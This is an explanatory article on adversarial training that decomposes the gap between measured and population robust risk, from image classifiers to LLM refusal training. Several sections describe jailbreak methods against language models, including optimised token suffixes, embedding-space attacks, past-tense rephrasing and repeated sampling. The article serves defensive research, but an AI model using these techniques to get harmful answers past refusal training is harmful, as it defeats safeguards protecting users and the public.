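# Empirical and population robust risk in adversarial training

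## Adversarial training and the two risks

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep working when someone deliberately alters its inputs. It adds a step to ordinary training, which adjusts a model to do well on a set of examples. The training program first changes each example, within set limits, so that the model does as badly on it as possible, and then adjusts the model to do well on the changed version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to large language models, where the aim is to stop the model from answering harmful requests. Models trained this way still fail on some inputs, and the cause can be either the search for damaging changes or the examples the search started from.

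### Loss, training set and data distribution

CIFAR10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Its label $y$ gives its class. In this example, the classifier is a neural network that outputs a probability for each class. Its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts.

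A *loss function* $L(\theta, x, y)$ turns that output into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.01.

The *training set* $D$ is the finite list of labelled photographs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ that the classifier learns from; for CIFAR10, $n$ is 50,000. The *data distribution* $q$ gives the probability of each possible pair of photograph and label in the classifier's intended use. Since $q$ is unknown, training uses $D$ in its place. The average loss over $D$ is the *empirical risk*, and the average loss over $q$ is the *population risk*. Training can directly lower only the empirical risk, although the population risk is the one that matters to users.

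Textbook theory assumes that the training photographs are independent draws from $q$. In practice that is often false. Mądry and Kolter point out near the start of their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, that people run models on distributions other than the one they trained on. For example, the CIFAR10 photographs came from the web, and a classifier on a warehouse camera would see different images.

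### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An *adversarial example* is a natural-looking input that someone has carefully altered, but only slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for barely visible changes that maximised its error. Lecture notes from MIT show a typical case, in which adding noise too faint for a person to see makes a classifier label a picture of a pig as an airliner.

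There is an argument that a classifier ought to ignore such changes. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below that precision. They also explained why classifiers react anyway. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the colour values. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. With 3,072 values and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the score rises by about $12m$. Taking twelve values of average weight from zero to full brightness would have the same effect,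 yet here no value has moved by more than one step. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so the attacker has to search for the change.

The *perturbation set* $\Delta$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to one input. For images, researchers most often allow every change that moves no colour value by more than a fixed amount:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } j\}.$$

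A common limit for CIFAR10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness steps. Other definitions limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ or the number of values that change. The choice of $\Delta$ is a modelling decision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that gave adversarial training its standard form, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose $\Delta$ to approximate the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and left better approximations to later work. A photograph rotated by a few degrees also looks the same to a person, but it usually lies far outside the set above.

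### The min-max objective

Everything that follows rests on the *robust loss*, the highest loss that any allowed change can produce on one example:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x, y; \theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If an unmodified cat photograph has a loss of 0.1, and one perturbation in $\Delta$ raises the loss to 4.6, then the robust loss is at least 4.6, even if nearly every other perturbation is harmless.

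There are again two ways to average it. The *empirical robust risk* is the average robust loss over the training set, and the *population robust risk* is the average robust loss over the data distribution:

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x, y; \theta)\big].$$

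For the running case, $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ describes how badly an ideal attacker could hurt the classifier on the 50,000 training photographs. $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ describes how badly the same attacker could hurt it on the photographs it will meet in use. Adversarial training minimises the empirical one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

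The *inner maximisation* looks for the worst change to a single input while the model stays fixed. The *outer minimisation* looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after those changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective with an average over the distribution, which is the goal. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, wrote both versions and kept them apart. (Anyone comparing the papers should watch the letter $\mathcal{D}$, which means the distribution in both of these works and the training set in some later ones.)

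In code, the procedure is a loop:

1. Draw a small batch of training photographs.
2. For each one, search $\Delta$ for a change that gives a high loss, usually by projected gradient descent, which climbs the loss in small steps and stays inside $\Delta$.
3. Compute how the loss on the changed photographs depends on $\theta$, and move $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Return to step 1 and attack afresh, since the changes that hurt the old parameters may not hurt the new ones.

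For a deep network, step 2 yields a good change with no proof that it is the worst one. Simple models escape this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the case of logistic regression, a two-class model with labels $y = \pm 1$ and score $w \cdot x + b$. The worst change shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ against the correct class, which costs exactly $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss is therefore

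$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b))\big),$$

and no search is necessary. (The formula as printed in the paper multiplies the $\varepsilon$ term by $y$ as well, which gives the wrong sign for one of the two classes.)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the population robust risk is the probability that at least one allowed change to a fresh example makes the classifier wrong. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call this robust classification error in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Robust accuracy is one minus this error.

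The objective is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the robust loss on a photograph is low enough, no change in $\Delta$ can fool the classifier on that photograph, whatever method the attacker uses. But the guarantee requires the exact maximum over $\Delta$, and it covers only the photographs in the average. Estimates of robust accuracy have the same limits, because researchers obtain them by running an attack that only approximates the maximum on a finite sample of held-out test photographs from $q$.

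### What changes for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers put most chat models through *refusal training*, which is further training on examples where the right response to a harmful request is to decline. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a model despite that training. *Over-refusal* occurs when a model declines a harmless request.

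Adversarial training for LLMs aims to ensure that no prompt draws out a harmful answer, rather than to preserve a correct label under small changes to the input. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from label invariance to output safety, in which a prompt matters mainly as a possible trigger and its exact meaning need not stay fixed.

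*MixAT* (2025) defines several forms of attack. A prompt-level attack rewrites the whole request. A token-level attack changes or adds tokens, often a suffix that looks like gibberish, which the attacker optimises until the harmful answer becomes likely. Running a text attack in every training step takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of length 20, and gradients are only a rough guide to which ones will work. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single attack with the best-known suffix method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

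Their way round this was to leave the text alone. The first thing a language model does with a token $v$ is to look up its *embedding*, a vector $E(v)$ of typically a few thousand numbers. An *embedding-space attack* changes those vectors directly. For a prompt of $k$ tokens, the model receives

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_k) + \delta_k, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for each } i,$$

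and because the numbers vary continuously, gradient methods from the image setting apply again. Researchers call training against such attacks continuous adversarial training. The cost of text attacks remains the usual reason for it, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument.

The altered vectors generally match no real token, so nobody could type them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that commercial services usually accept only text and that embeddings differ between models. The threat is real for open models, because anyone with the weights can feed in any vectors they like. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) studied the attack in that setting. In training, though, embedding attacks mostly serve as a substitute for text attacks because they take less computation.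 Whether robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks is a separate question, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) treats as needing an explanation.

The loss changes as well. Each training example now holds a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and a safe answer $y_{\mathrm{safe}}$, which in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues was always the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that." Leaving aside some practical cut-offs, their basic loss is

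$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{safe}} \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{harm}} \mid x + \delta),$$

so training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The attack, however, picks the $\delta$ that maximises only $p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{harm}} \mid x + \delta)$. Strictly speaking this is no longer a min-max problem, because the inner search and the outer training pursue different quantities. A perfect search for the harmful answer could still miss the change that maximises the training loss, for instance one that makes the refusal very unlikely without making that particular harmful answer likely. Hu and colleagues write both terms inside the maximum, which restores the textbook form on paper.

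A model could do well on this loss by refusing everything. Training therefore also penalizes the model when it stops answering a separate set of ordinary instructions normally, or uses another term to keep it close to its original behaviour.

"Population" needs a new meaning too. Hu and colleagues start from a distribution $q$ over all natural-language pairs of prompt and response, and then restrict it to the pairs whose response is harmful:

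$$\tilde{q}(x, y) = q(x, y \mid h(y) = 1),$$

where $h(y) = 1$ marks a harmful response. Sampling from $\tilde{q}$ means drawing a harmful response first and then a prompt that would naturally come with it. Their main text defines the population robust risk over $q$ and the proof in their appendix defines it over $\tilde{q}$, the version that their method targets. Either way the definition carries an assumption, since an attacker chooses prompts for their effect and has no reason to sample them in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text.

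### How researchers score an attack

Studies of language models usually report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues, for example, took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had an automated judge score each answer between 0 and 1 for harmfulness. They counted an attack as successful on a request if the answer to any attempt scored above 0.5, and some attacks made about a thousand attempts per request.

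If the judge is right, the attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of the listed requests on which the best attack of the same kind could succeed. It gives little information about requests outside the list. The rate also rises with the number of attempts, so rates from two papers are comparable only when the requests, the attempts and the judge match. It should be reported with a measure of over-refusal, such as the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model answers, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

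### Weak attack or wrong examples

Suppose an adversarially trained model refuses a harmful request but answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense. One possible explanation is that the attack used in training was too weak, and a better search around the training prompts would have exposed the flaw so that training could remove it. The other is that the search was good enough but started from the wrong prompts, or too few of them, so the model never trained on anything close to a past-tense request.

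The diagnosis depends partly on the perturbation set. If $\Delta$ contains every rewording of a prompt, as in the prompt-level attacks that *MixAT* defines, then it contains the past-tense version, and the inner search failed to find it. If $\Delta$ contains only small shifts of the embeddings, it cannot contain a rewording with a different number of tokens, because the attack adds one vector to each existing token, so only another training prompt could have covered that case.

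When an adversarially trained model fails, the attack used in training may have been too weak, or the training examples may have been the wrong ones or too few. Hu and colleagues argue that the examples have been neglected for language models. If they are right, a developer with spare computing power should put more of it into finding new prompts and less into stronger attacks on the old ones.

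## How the total error splits into parts

During adversarial training, a developer can observe only the average loss that the attack causes on the training examples. The population robust risk, which describes the model in use, can be much higher. The difference between the two is the sum of a part that comes from the examples and a part that comes from the attack.

### The identity

Take a finished model, so that its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. For training example $i$, the attack returns some change $\hat\delta_i$ from the perturbation set $\Delta$. The *attacked loss* is the average loss that these changes cause:

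$$R_{\mathrm{att}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \hat\delta_i, y_i).$$

Subtract it from the population robust risk, then add and subtract the empirical robust risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{att}} = \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}})}_{\text{data-approximation gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{emp}} - R_{\mathrm{att}})}_{\text{inner-maximisation error}}.$$

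The *data-approximation gap* is the part of the total error that would remain if the attack were perfect. The *inner-maximisation error* is the extra loss that a perfect attack would cause on the same training examples.

The inner-maximisation error is never negative. The robust loss is a maximum over $\Delta$, and $\hat\delta_i$ belongs to $\Delta$, so the loss at $\hat\delta_i$ cannot exceed that maximum. This is true of every example and therefore of the average. It is also true whatever objective the attack uses. For example, embedding attacks on language models that maximise only the probability of a harmful answer still return a member of $\Delta$. The inequality can fail only if the attack returns a perturbation outside $\Delta$.

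Researchers usually can't compute this error for deep networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Researchers can still find a lower bound on the error by running a stronger attack, because any extra loss it finds is loss the weaker attack missed. For example, Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network with projected gradient descent. The network classified 50.0% of test photographs correctly under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1, the 7-step attack fell short of the true maximum by an average of at least 0.042 per photograph.

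Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined the same shortfall for the whole data distribution and called it the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They pointed out that the ordinary loss on fresh test examples is correct on average, so a larger test set gives a better estimate. The attacked loss is too low on average, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described reported robustness scores as potentially loose bounds in the wrong direction, since an attack gives a lower bound on the risk and a defender wants an upper bound.

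The data-approximation gap is positive when the training examples are easier to defend than the inputs the model will receive, and negative when they are harder. A developer may deliberately make them harder by collecting prompts that already break the model. Hu and colleagues, for instance, generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best. A model could plausibly have a higher robust loss on such a set than on the prompts people actually send.

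### Coverage error and sampling error

A training set can misrepresent the target distribution $q$ because it is small or because it came from somewhere else. Let $s$ be the distribution that the training examples really come from, such as the prompts that a team of contractors would write if someone asked them for harmful requests. Write $R_{\mathrm{src}}$ for the average robust loss over $s$. Then

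$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}} = \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{src}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{src}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

*Sampling error* shrinks as the training set grows. For a model fixed before the examples are drawn, it is zero on average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation with $n$ independent examples is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 for 100 examples and 0.005 for 10,000. A trained model's sampling error is usually larger because its parameters were fitted to these same examples. Its empirical robust risk then tends to be lower than its population robust risk, which makes the sampling error positive.

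For a fixed model, *coverage error* does not depend on $n$. If the contractors never write in the past tense, another million prompts from them will not contain a past-tense request.

When a kind of prompt is missing from the training set, the probability of this happening by chance helps to tell the two errors apart. Suppose 10% of the prompts in $q$ are in the past tense. The probability that 100 independent draws from $q$ contain none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so their absence would almost certainly mean that the training prompts came from a different source. If they made up only 1% of $q$, the probability would be 37%, and chance could easily explain their absence.

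This kind of diagnosis has a precedent in ordinary image classification. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) investigated why classifiers were less accurate on new test photographs than on the established test sets. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old test photographs over the years, or the new photographs might have come from a somewhat different distribution. The study compared many models from about a decade of work, because a single model could not distinguish between these causes. If tuning were to blame, the later models, which had been tuned more, should have lost much of their lead on the new photographs. Their lead grew instead, and the study attributed the drop mainly to the change in distribution. The study involved no attacker, so it does not measure the coverage error in a robust loss, but it shows that researchers can gather evidence about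 the cause of a gap without knowing either distribution.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why the empirical robust risk is a poor guide for language models. Small datasets cannot cover the diversity of open-ended language, and robust learning needs many examples. These correspond roughly to coverage error and sampling error. Their formal definition, however, treats the training set as $n$ independent draws from $q$ itself, so $s = q$, the coverage error is zero, and the whole gap is sampling error. But the harmful behaviours in their experiments came from the training portion of HarmBench, a public benchmark that is not a random sample of natural language. Their complaint about past-tense and translated prompts makes more sense as a complaint about coverage.

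### Where the split comes from

Hu and colleagues argue that the failures of current methods "stem from the decomposition of the robust risk", a decomposition they credit to Mądry and colleagues. They define both risks and name a "data distribution approximation error" and an "adversarial optimization error", but they do not write the identity above.

The paper they credit doesn't split the error either. Mądry and colleagues divided only the task, into an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation. They mention finite samples in a passing remark about the history of robust optimisation and in an appendix, which notes that sampled inputs must stand in for the unknown distribution before turning to the case of a single example. Their argument doesn't address how far a training set might differ from the distribution.

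None of this affects the algebra, which follows from the definitions. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) provide a closer precedent in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, where they defined both the population and the empirical risk under attack. They warned that controlling the gap between the two would still not give a guarantee, because nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, which makes the empirical risk itself hard to estimate.

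### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Let the loss be 1 when a language model gives a harmful answer and 0 when it refuses. The robust loss on a prompt is 1 if any prompt change in the set $\Delta$ gets a harmful answer, and its average over a group of prompts is the fraction of those prompts that an ideal attacker could exploit. Suppose the training set contains only familiar kinds of prompt and is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

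| Kind of prompt | Share in use | Share in training | Exact robust loss | Loss the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Missing | 10% | 0% | 0.80 | none, as the attack never ran on it |

The three averages are

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} = 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.116, \qquad R_{\mathrm{emp}} = 0.04, \qquad R_{\mathrm{att}} = 0.03.$$

The developer measures a robust risk of 0.03, but the true value is 0.116. The data-approximation gap accounts for $0.116 - 0.04 = 0.076$ of the 0.086 difference, and all of that gap is coverage error. The inner-maximisation error accounts for the remaining $0.04 - 0.03 = 0.010$.

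A perfect attack would remove only the 0.010. The developer would then measure 0.04, but the model would be no safer. If the developer then retrained the model until no change in $\Delta$ worked on any familiar prompt, and its behaviour on the missing kind stayed the same, the population robust risk would still be 0.080. Bringing the missing kind down to the familiar level of 0.04 instead would have cut the population robust risk to 0.040.

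The relative size of the two errors depends on the share of missing prompts, which this example sets at an invented 10%. The data-approximation gap here is 0.76 times that share, so it equals the inner-maximisation error when the share is about 1.3%. Below that, the inner-maximisation error is larger. Showing that one error dominates for real models requires an estimate of how common the missing prompts are, as well as evidence that they work.

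The errors can also cancel. Suppose instead that the missing kind makes up a quarter of all prompts and the model never fails on it. The population robust risk is then $0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.03$, the same number the developer sees. The two match by coincidence, because the data-approximation gap of −0.010 offsets the inner-maximisation error of +0.010.

### The other optimisation error

The identity compares two numbers for one model. Learning theorists usually ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one that the same kind of network could have become. This difference is the *excess risk*, and Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, split it into four terms. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that training produced, $\theta^*$ the ones with the lowest population robust risk, and $\bar\theta$ the ones with the lowest empirical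 robust risk. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\hat\theta) - R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta^*) ={}& \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\hat\theta) - R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat\theta) - R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\bar\theta)}_{\text{optimisation gap}} \\
&+ \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\bar\theta) - R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta^*)}_{\text{zero or negative}} + \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta^*) - R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta^*)}_{\text{zero on average}}.
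\end{aligned}$$

Their generalisation gap is the data-approximation gap of the trained model. It contains no coverage error, because they assume independent draws from the target distribution. Their optimisation gap is the *outer optimisation error*, the amount by which the trained model's empirical robust risk exceeds the lowest achievable value.

Of the other two terms, $R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\bar\theta) - R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta^*)$ is never positive because $\bar\theta$ minimises the empirical robust risk, and $R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta^*) - R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta^*)$ averages to zero over random training sets because $\theta^*$ depends only on the distribution. So on average, the excess risk is at most the generalisation gap plus the outer optimisation error. Wang and colleagues focus on the generalisation gap, which they bound through the effect of replacing a single training example.

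"Optimisation error" has two meanings in this literature. Hu and colleagues use it for a shortfall in the search for a damaging change $\delta$, and Wang and colleagues for a shortfall in the search for good parameters $\theta$. Poor parameters leave a high loss on the training examples, which the developer can see, whereas a poor attack makes the loss look misleadingly low. The four-term formula does not account for poor attacks, because every risk in it uses the exact maximum.

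Wang and colleagues say that earlier experiments found narrow optimisation gaps. Such evidence is only as good as the attack behind it. If the loss is never negative, the outer optimisation error cannot exceed the empirical robust risk of the trained model:

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat\theta) - R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\bar\theta) \le R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat\theta) = R_{\mathrm{att}}(\hat\theta) + \text{inner-maximisation error}.$$

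In the worked example, this caps the outer error at 0.04. A developer who knows only the 0.03 figure cannot cap that error without an independent reason to trust the attack.

The excess risk also doesn't measure how good the best model is. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. They attributed this to the networks' limited capacity. When they trained larger networks against the same attack, the final training loss was lower. If a network is too small to be both robust and accurate, its excess risk may be close to zero while its population robust risk is high, and new examples or a better attack won't help much.

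### A rewording can count on either side

The size of each error depends on which changes belong to $\Delta$. In the worked example, $\Delta$ held only small changes, so a request of the missing kind counted as a new data point. Suppose $\Delta$ also includes rewordings, and an attacker can reword any familiar prompt into one of the missing kind, with the same robust loss of 0.80. If those rewordings are the most damaging changes available, the exact robust loss is 0.80 on every prompt. The population and empirical robust risks are then both 0.80, and the data-approximation gap is zero. The training attack, which tried only small changes, still found a loss of 0.03, so the inner-maximisation error is 0.77.

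The model and its failures are the same as before, but the error was mostly a data problem and is now entirely an attack problem. The population robust risk has also risen from 0.116 to 0.80, because an attacker with the large $\Delta$ picks the dangerous wording every time, while with the small $\Delta$ only one prompt in ten arrived in that wording by chance.

The choice of $\Delta$ matters especially for the paper by Hu and colleagues, who removed the limit on the size of the embedding changes (their settings list a radius of $10^7$) and controlled the attack only through the number of steps, 20 for one model and 40 for the other. Taken literally, an unlimited $\Delta$ lets the attacker turn the embeddings of a prompt into those of any other prompt with the same number of tokens. For a given pair of harmful and safe answers, the exact robust loss would then depend only on the prompt's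 length, so adding new wordings to the training set could barely change the data-approximation gap.

The argument needs a smaller perturbation set, such as the changes that a few dozen steps can reach. This is a sensible reading, but what the steps can reach depends on the model's gradients, so the set changes during training, and the division between the two errors changes with it.

### Retraining moves every term

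The identity is exact for a fixed model, but it does not predict what happens when a developer improves one part and retrains. The model learns from whatever the attack finds, so a different attack produces different parameters, and every term in the identity depends on them.

In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network against a one-step attack, which moves each colour value once, by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction that looks most damaging from the starting point. The trained network classified 95.1% of test photographs correctly under that same attack, compared with 90.3% of unmodified ones. Under a seven-step attack with the same limit on the changes, its accuracy was 0.0%. They explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit to. Training had made the attack weak, so the inner-maximisation error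 measured before training would have been a poor guide to the error afterwards.

Held-out test examples do not get round this. Suppose a developer runs the same attack on training prompts and on fresh ones and compares the losses. The measured difference is

$$\text{data-approximation gap} - (\text{inner error on fresh prompts} - \text{inner error on training prompts}).$$

If the attack works less well on fresh prompts, the measured difference is too small and the model appears to generalise better than it does.

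The interaction can also be helpful. In the worked example, retraining with a stronger attack might leave the robust loss on the familiar prompts at 0.04 but teach the model to refuse more generally, so that the loss on the missing kind drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The population robust risk would then fall from 0.116 to 0.086, a gain of 0.030 from fixing an error of 0.010. The sizes of the two errors therefore don't show where extra computing power will help most. Finding that out requires retraining with each ingredient changed separately, as Hu and colleagues did when they trained one model on their new prompts without any embedding attack.

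### Attackers choose their prompts and try again

The population robust risk takes the worst case over changes to each starting point, then averages over starting points. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences make the same assumption, that the attacker receives a random draw from the data distribution and may alter it slightly. They looked for a real system where the attacker would have to keep the change undetectable and found no compelling example. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Malware authors can write any program that has the effect they want, and have no reason to start from a randomly chosen one.

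In the worked example with the original $\Delta$, an attacker who discovers the missing kind of prompt will send nothing else and succeed 80% of the time. The 11.6% average is the success rate of an attacker who picks prompts at random. Uesato and colleagues said they would have preferred to measure the highest loss on any possible input, which the average can only understate. They used the average instead because they could search near known examples but not the whole input space.

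Retrying makes a low average less reassuring still. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With a 1% failure rate and 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for 100 attempts and about 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 attempts. A script can easily make 1,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues' simplest attack sends each harmful request unchanged and samples 1,000 answers. This can work because a chat model normally picks its words partly at random.

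Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can help the defender. If a model always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, the attacker's chance on a random request stays at 1% no matter how often they repeat it. Most models presumably fall between this case and full independence. When each request has its own fixed success rate and the average is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 blind repetitions succeeds is at most about 63%. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the next prompt.

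Such an attacker also undermines the assumption that $q$ is fixed. Gilmer and colleagues note that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample from, and the prompts a developer covers today may not be the ones attackers use next month.

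Hu and colleagues have a practical reason to work with an average anyway. Their training budget is limited, and they would rather use it on prompts that naturally go with harmful answers than on strings that hardly anyone would produce. This reasoning is sound for ordinary users and for attackers who copy well-known tricks, but weaker for someone who keeps testing prompts until one works. Their evaluation is closer to that last case, since their overall score counts a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it. In the worked example, making every familiar prompt safe cuts the population robust risk from 0.116 to 0.080, but an attacker who knows the missing kind of prompt still succeeds 80% of the time.

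## How many examples robust learning needs

The inner-maximisation error is zero if the attack used in training always finds the worst change, and the coverage error is zero if the training examples are independent draws from the target distribution $q$. Under both assumptions, only sampling error separates the loss a developer measures from the population robust risk. Most theory on the subject makes these assumptions and concerns how many examples are needed to reduce the sampling error.

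In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on training data and robustness. They concluded that a model needs more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be just accurate. They also found that most of the formal work uses very simple artificial data, which allows exact calculation but resembles few real datasets.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

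The best-known calculation of this kind is the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. A fair coin picks the label $y = \pm 1$, and the input is then

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The learner does not know the class mean $\theta^*$. Its length is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. With $c = 1/2$ and the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR10 photograph, $\sigma$ is about 3.7, so noise swamps the signal in any single entry.

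One training example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Use $w = y_1 x_1$ as the weights of a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. These weights equal $\theta^*$ plus noise $\sigma g_1$. On a fresh example with $y = +1$, the score is

$$w \cdot x = \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \sigma\,\theta^* \cdot (g_1 + g) + \sigma^2\, g_1 \cdot g.$$

The term $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ equals $d$. The other terms have mean zero, and the larger of them has a typical size of $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$. If $c$ is small, the score is almost always positive, because thousands of weak signals add up in the right direction while the noise mostly cancels. With the numbers above, the classifier misclassifies well under one in a thousand fresh examples.

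An attacker who shifts every entry of the input by $\varepsilon$ against the correct class lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, as in the logistic-regression formula earlier. The entries of $w$ are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, and a standard normal variable has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is roughly $0.8\,\sigma d$. Noise that cancelled in the ordinary score now adds up, because the attacker can choose the direction of each shift based on the sign of the corresponding entry of $w$.

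Averaging over $n$ examples, with $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, cuts the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The damage due to noise is then about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$, and it stays below the signal $d$ only if

$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

This is where the square root of the dimension comes from. The argument is rough, but Schmidt and colleagues proved a rigorous version. For $\varepsilon$ between $\frac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ gives a robust error of at most 1%, and for smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is enough.

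Suppose $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = 1/2$ as before, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $\pm 1$, and the attack is somewhat larger, with $\varepsilon = 1/2$. The robust error is then about 98% with one training example, about 14% with four, and below 0.001% with sixteen.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm, whatever its computing power, so the problem is not just a poor choice of the averaging classifier. In this bound, $\theta^*$ is random, with independent standard normal entries, so nobody can build it into the algorithm in advance.

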